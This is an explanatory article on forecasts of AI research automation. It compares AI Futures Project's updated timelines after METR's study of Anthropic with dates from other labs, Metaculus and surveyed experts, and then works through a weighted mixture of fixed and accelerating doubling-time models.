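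The group also used revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and estimated how much a company with an automated coder would earn. All three approaches gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. But the same few forecasters guessed the target horizon, uplift and revenue, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had made the estimates. AI Futures Project admits that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

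### Dates after METR's Anthropic study

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) to METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculated a research speed-up of 1.7 times. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

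They switched to a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company has one when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
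| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before METR's study | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The November dates come from several methods. Research taste here means skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
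| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift gained with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The straight-line extensions of research taste and automation levels both give dates in 2027, even though they assume that automating research won't accelerate progress further. For this milestone, the size of any further acceleration matters less than whether METR's estimate of the current pace is right and whether the measures capture what a superhuman researcher needs. A forecaster who assumes a fixed doubling time but accepts the new, faster rate gets almost the same date as one who expects further acceleration.

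The bottom row is the least convincing. Lifland and colleagues ran the model many times with different assumptions and discarded every run without a speed-up of about 1.7 times. That treats METR's estimate as exact, despite its wide margin of error. Suppose METR's finding is ten times as likely if the true speed-up is at least 1.7 as it is if the speed-up is smaller. A 4% prior chance of a speed-up that large would then rise to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.96), or 29%, whereas discarding the other runs raises it to 100%.

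The model's structure may also be wrong, in which case the surviving runs may match the present for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues, who acknowledged publishing in a hurry, looked for the cause of their error but reached no strong conclusion.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks much of the November update was overdue, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

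### What each forecast is dating

Forecasts from outside the group run from early 2027 to 2050. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, the next step after its research intern. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described such AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave odds for an AI that builds its own successor without human involvement. In September, the magazine Exame described a paper by more than 20 researchers that includes some tentative extrapolations for months-long research projects.

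Two other sources pool many people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and the forecasting site Metaculus runs long-standing questions on AGI.

| Source | What it dates | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Clark | AI builds its successor unaided | 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
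| Paper by more than 20 researchers | AI automates months-long research projects | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

Many of these dates are compatible because they refer to different milestones. The four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates comes from the definitions, because largely the same community answered both questions. The harder question includes a physical test, assembling a complicated model car. Likewise, two people who agree on a fixed four-month doubling time will give dates 14 months apart if one is forecasting when AI can complete month-long projects and the other year-long ones.

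The dates also come with different conditions. AI Futures Project forecasts what happens if development goes as fast as technically feasible. OpenAI's date is a goal, and companies can set goals they expect to miss. The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

The AI Futures Project's forecast is earlier than those experts', and definitions can't explain the gap. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, and that standard is at least as demanding as the institute's definition. The experts answered before METR's study, which may account for some of the gap. Most of it must come from disagreement about growth, and about how quickly skill at AI research would spread to law, medicine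 and everything else.

### How the forecasts have scored

AI 2027 made enough dated predictions for its creators to grade it. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July. The scenario's takeoff lasts from January to December 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that range becomes 32 to 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028.

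The score depends on the averaging method. In February, taking the mean of individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median gave 84%. The score also covers the early part of the scenario, where an accelerating forecast and a fixed-doubling one differ least, so a good score is weak evidence of whether the later acceleration will happen.

Uplift is the most relevant measure for that, and in August it was well behind the others, partly because AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large reversal in three months shows that the earlier measurements of uplift were poor.

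Progress on METR's tasks has been faster than the central curves in Lifland and Jurkovic's model. Thirteen months after the model's March 2025 starting point, the constant doubling time predicts an 80% horizon of 1.9 hours and the 10% rule predicts 2.4 hours, while Claude Mythos Preview's was about 4 hours. But Naam put OpenAI's 80% horizon on real research tasks at 16 minutes in October 2026, which is about the model's starting value for METR's tasks. Both results matter for scoring, because Lifland had chosen a very high threshold to allow for a gap between METR's tasks and real research.

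AI 2027's political predictions have done worse. It predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and AI Futures Project says this doesn't seem to have happened. The group called public awareness of AI its biggest error on the quantitative measures, at least according to the survey it had chosen.

More cautious forecasters have instead underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. These errors are a reason to move the experts' dates earlier, though not by a fixed amount, because someone can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about how much benchmark performance differs from performance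 on real work.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for making a prediction but argues that it probably won't come true. It also says it would have been better if Anthropic had also predicted what would happen on the way. Without such intermediate predictions, nobody could check the forecast until it was nearly due.

### A worked mixture of the two models

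A forecaster who can't choose between a fixed doubling time and a shrinking one can give each a weight. Suppose the target is an AI that succeeds half the time on research projects that would take a person a work-year. In September 2026, the best models had horizons of about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

If METR's tasks represent research perfectly, the target is log2(2,000 / 40), or 5.6, doublings away. If real research is about 33-fold behind, as Naam's comparison for OpenAI implies, the target is five doublings further away, for a total of 10.7. We assume the true number follows a bell curve with a median of 8.2 and 80% of its probability between these two values.

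In the fixed case, every doubling takes four months. In the accelerating case, the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, so N doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9^N) months. For 8.2 doublings, that is 33 months in the fixed case and 23 in the accelerating one.

| Case | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | July 2028 | May 2029 | March 2030 |
| Accelerating | March 2028 | August 2028 | December 2028 |
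| Half weight on each | April 2028 | October 2028 | December 2029 |

The way to combine the cases is to average their probabilities for each date, not the dates. For example, the fixed case gives a 27% probability by the end of 2028 and the accelerating case gives 95%, so equal weights give 61%.

| Target reached by the end of | 70% weight on fixed | Equal weights | 30% weight on fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
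| 2027 | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 2028 | 48% | 61% | 74% |
| 2029 | 87% | 91% | 95% |

The weights matter most for 2028. With a fixed doubling time, uncertainty about the distance to the target spreads the dates over 20 months, more than twice the nine months between the two medians. Better data on real research tasks could therefore narrow this forecast more than settling which growth model is right.

These probabilities are too confident because neither case allows for a slowdown. Suppose a third case, in which the horizon returns to its old doubling time of 207 days, gets a weight of 20% and the other two get 40% each. The chance of reaching the target by the end of 2029 then falls from 91% to 75%.

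If a new observation is three times as likely in the accelerating case as in the fixed one, equal weights become 3 to 1 in favour of acceleration, and the chance of reaching the target by the end of 2028 rises from 61% to 78%. METR's headline horizon will do little to distinguish the two cases for some time. For March 2027, the fixed case predicts about 113 hours and the accelerating case about 117. For September 2027, they predict about 320 and 418 hours. The predictions don't differ by more than a factor of two until March 2028, when they are about 900 and 2,000 hours.

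Other observations could move the weights sooner:

- If algorithmic efficiency at an AI company improves faster in each successive half-year, with staff and compute growing as before, acceleration should gain weight. A higher but steady rate supports a fixed doubling time shorter than four months.
- If the time between model generations falls while the gain from each generation stays the same, acceleration should gain weight, provided that the company isn't simply releasing smaller updates more often.
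- If growth in compute slows and capability slows in proportion, the loop is too weak to replace the missing compute. That favours the fixed case at best, and probably the third one.
- In a trial that randomly gives research teams more staff or more compute, large gains from extra staff alone would favour acceleration. If those teams mostly wait for experiments, it should lose weight.
- OpenAI's success rates on a fixed set of real tasks should mainly change the estimated distance to the target. They should change the weights only if their growth rate also keeps rising or falling.
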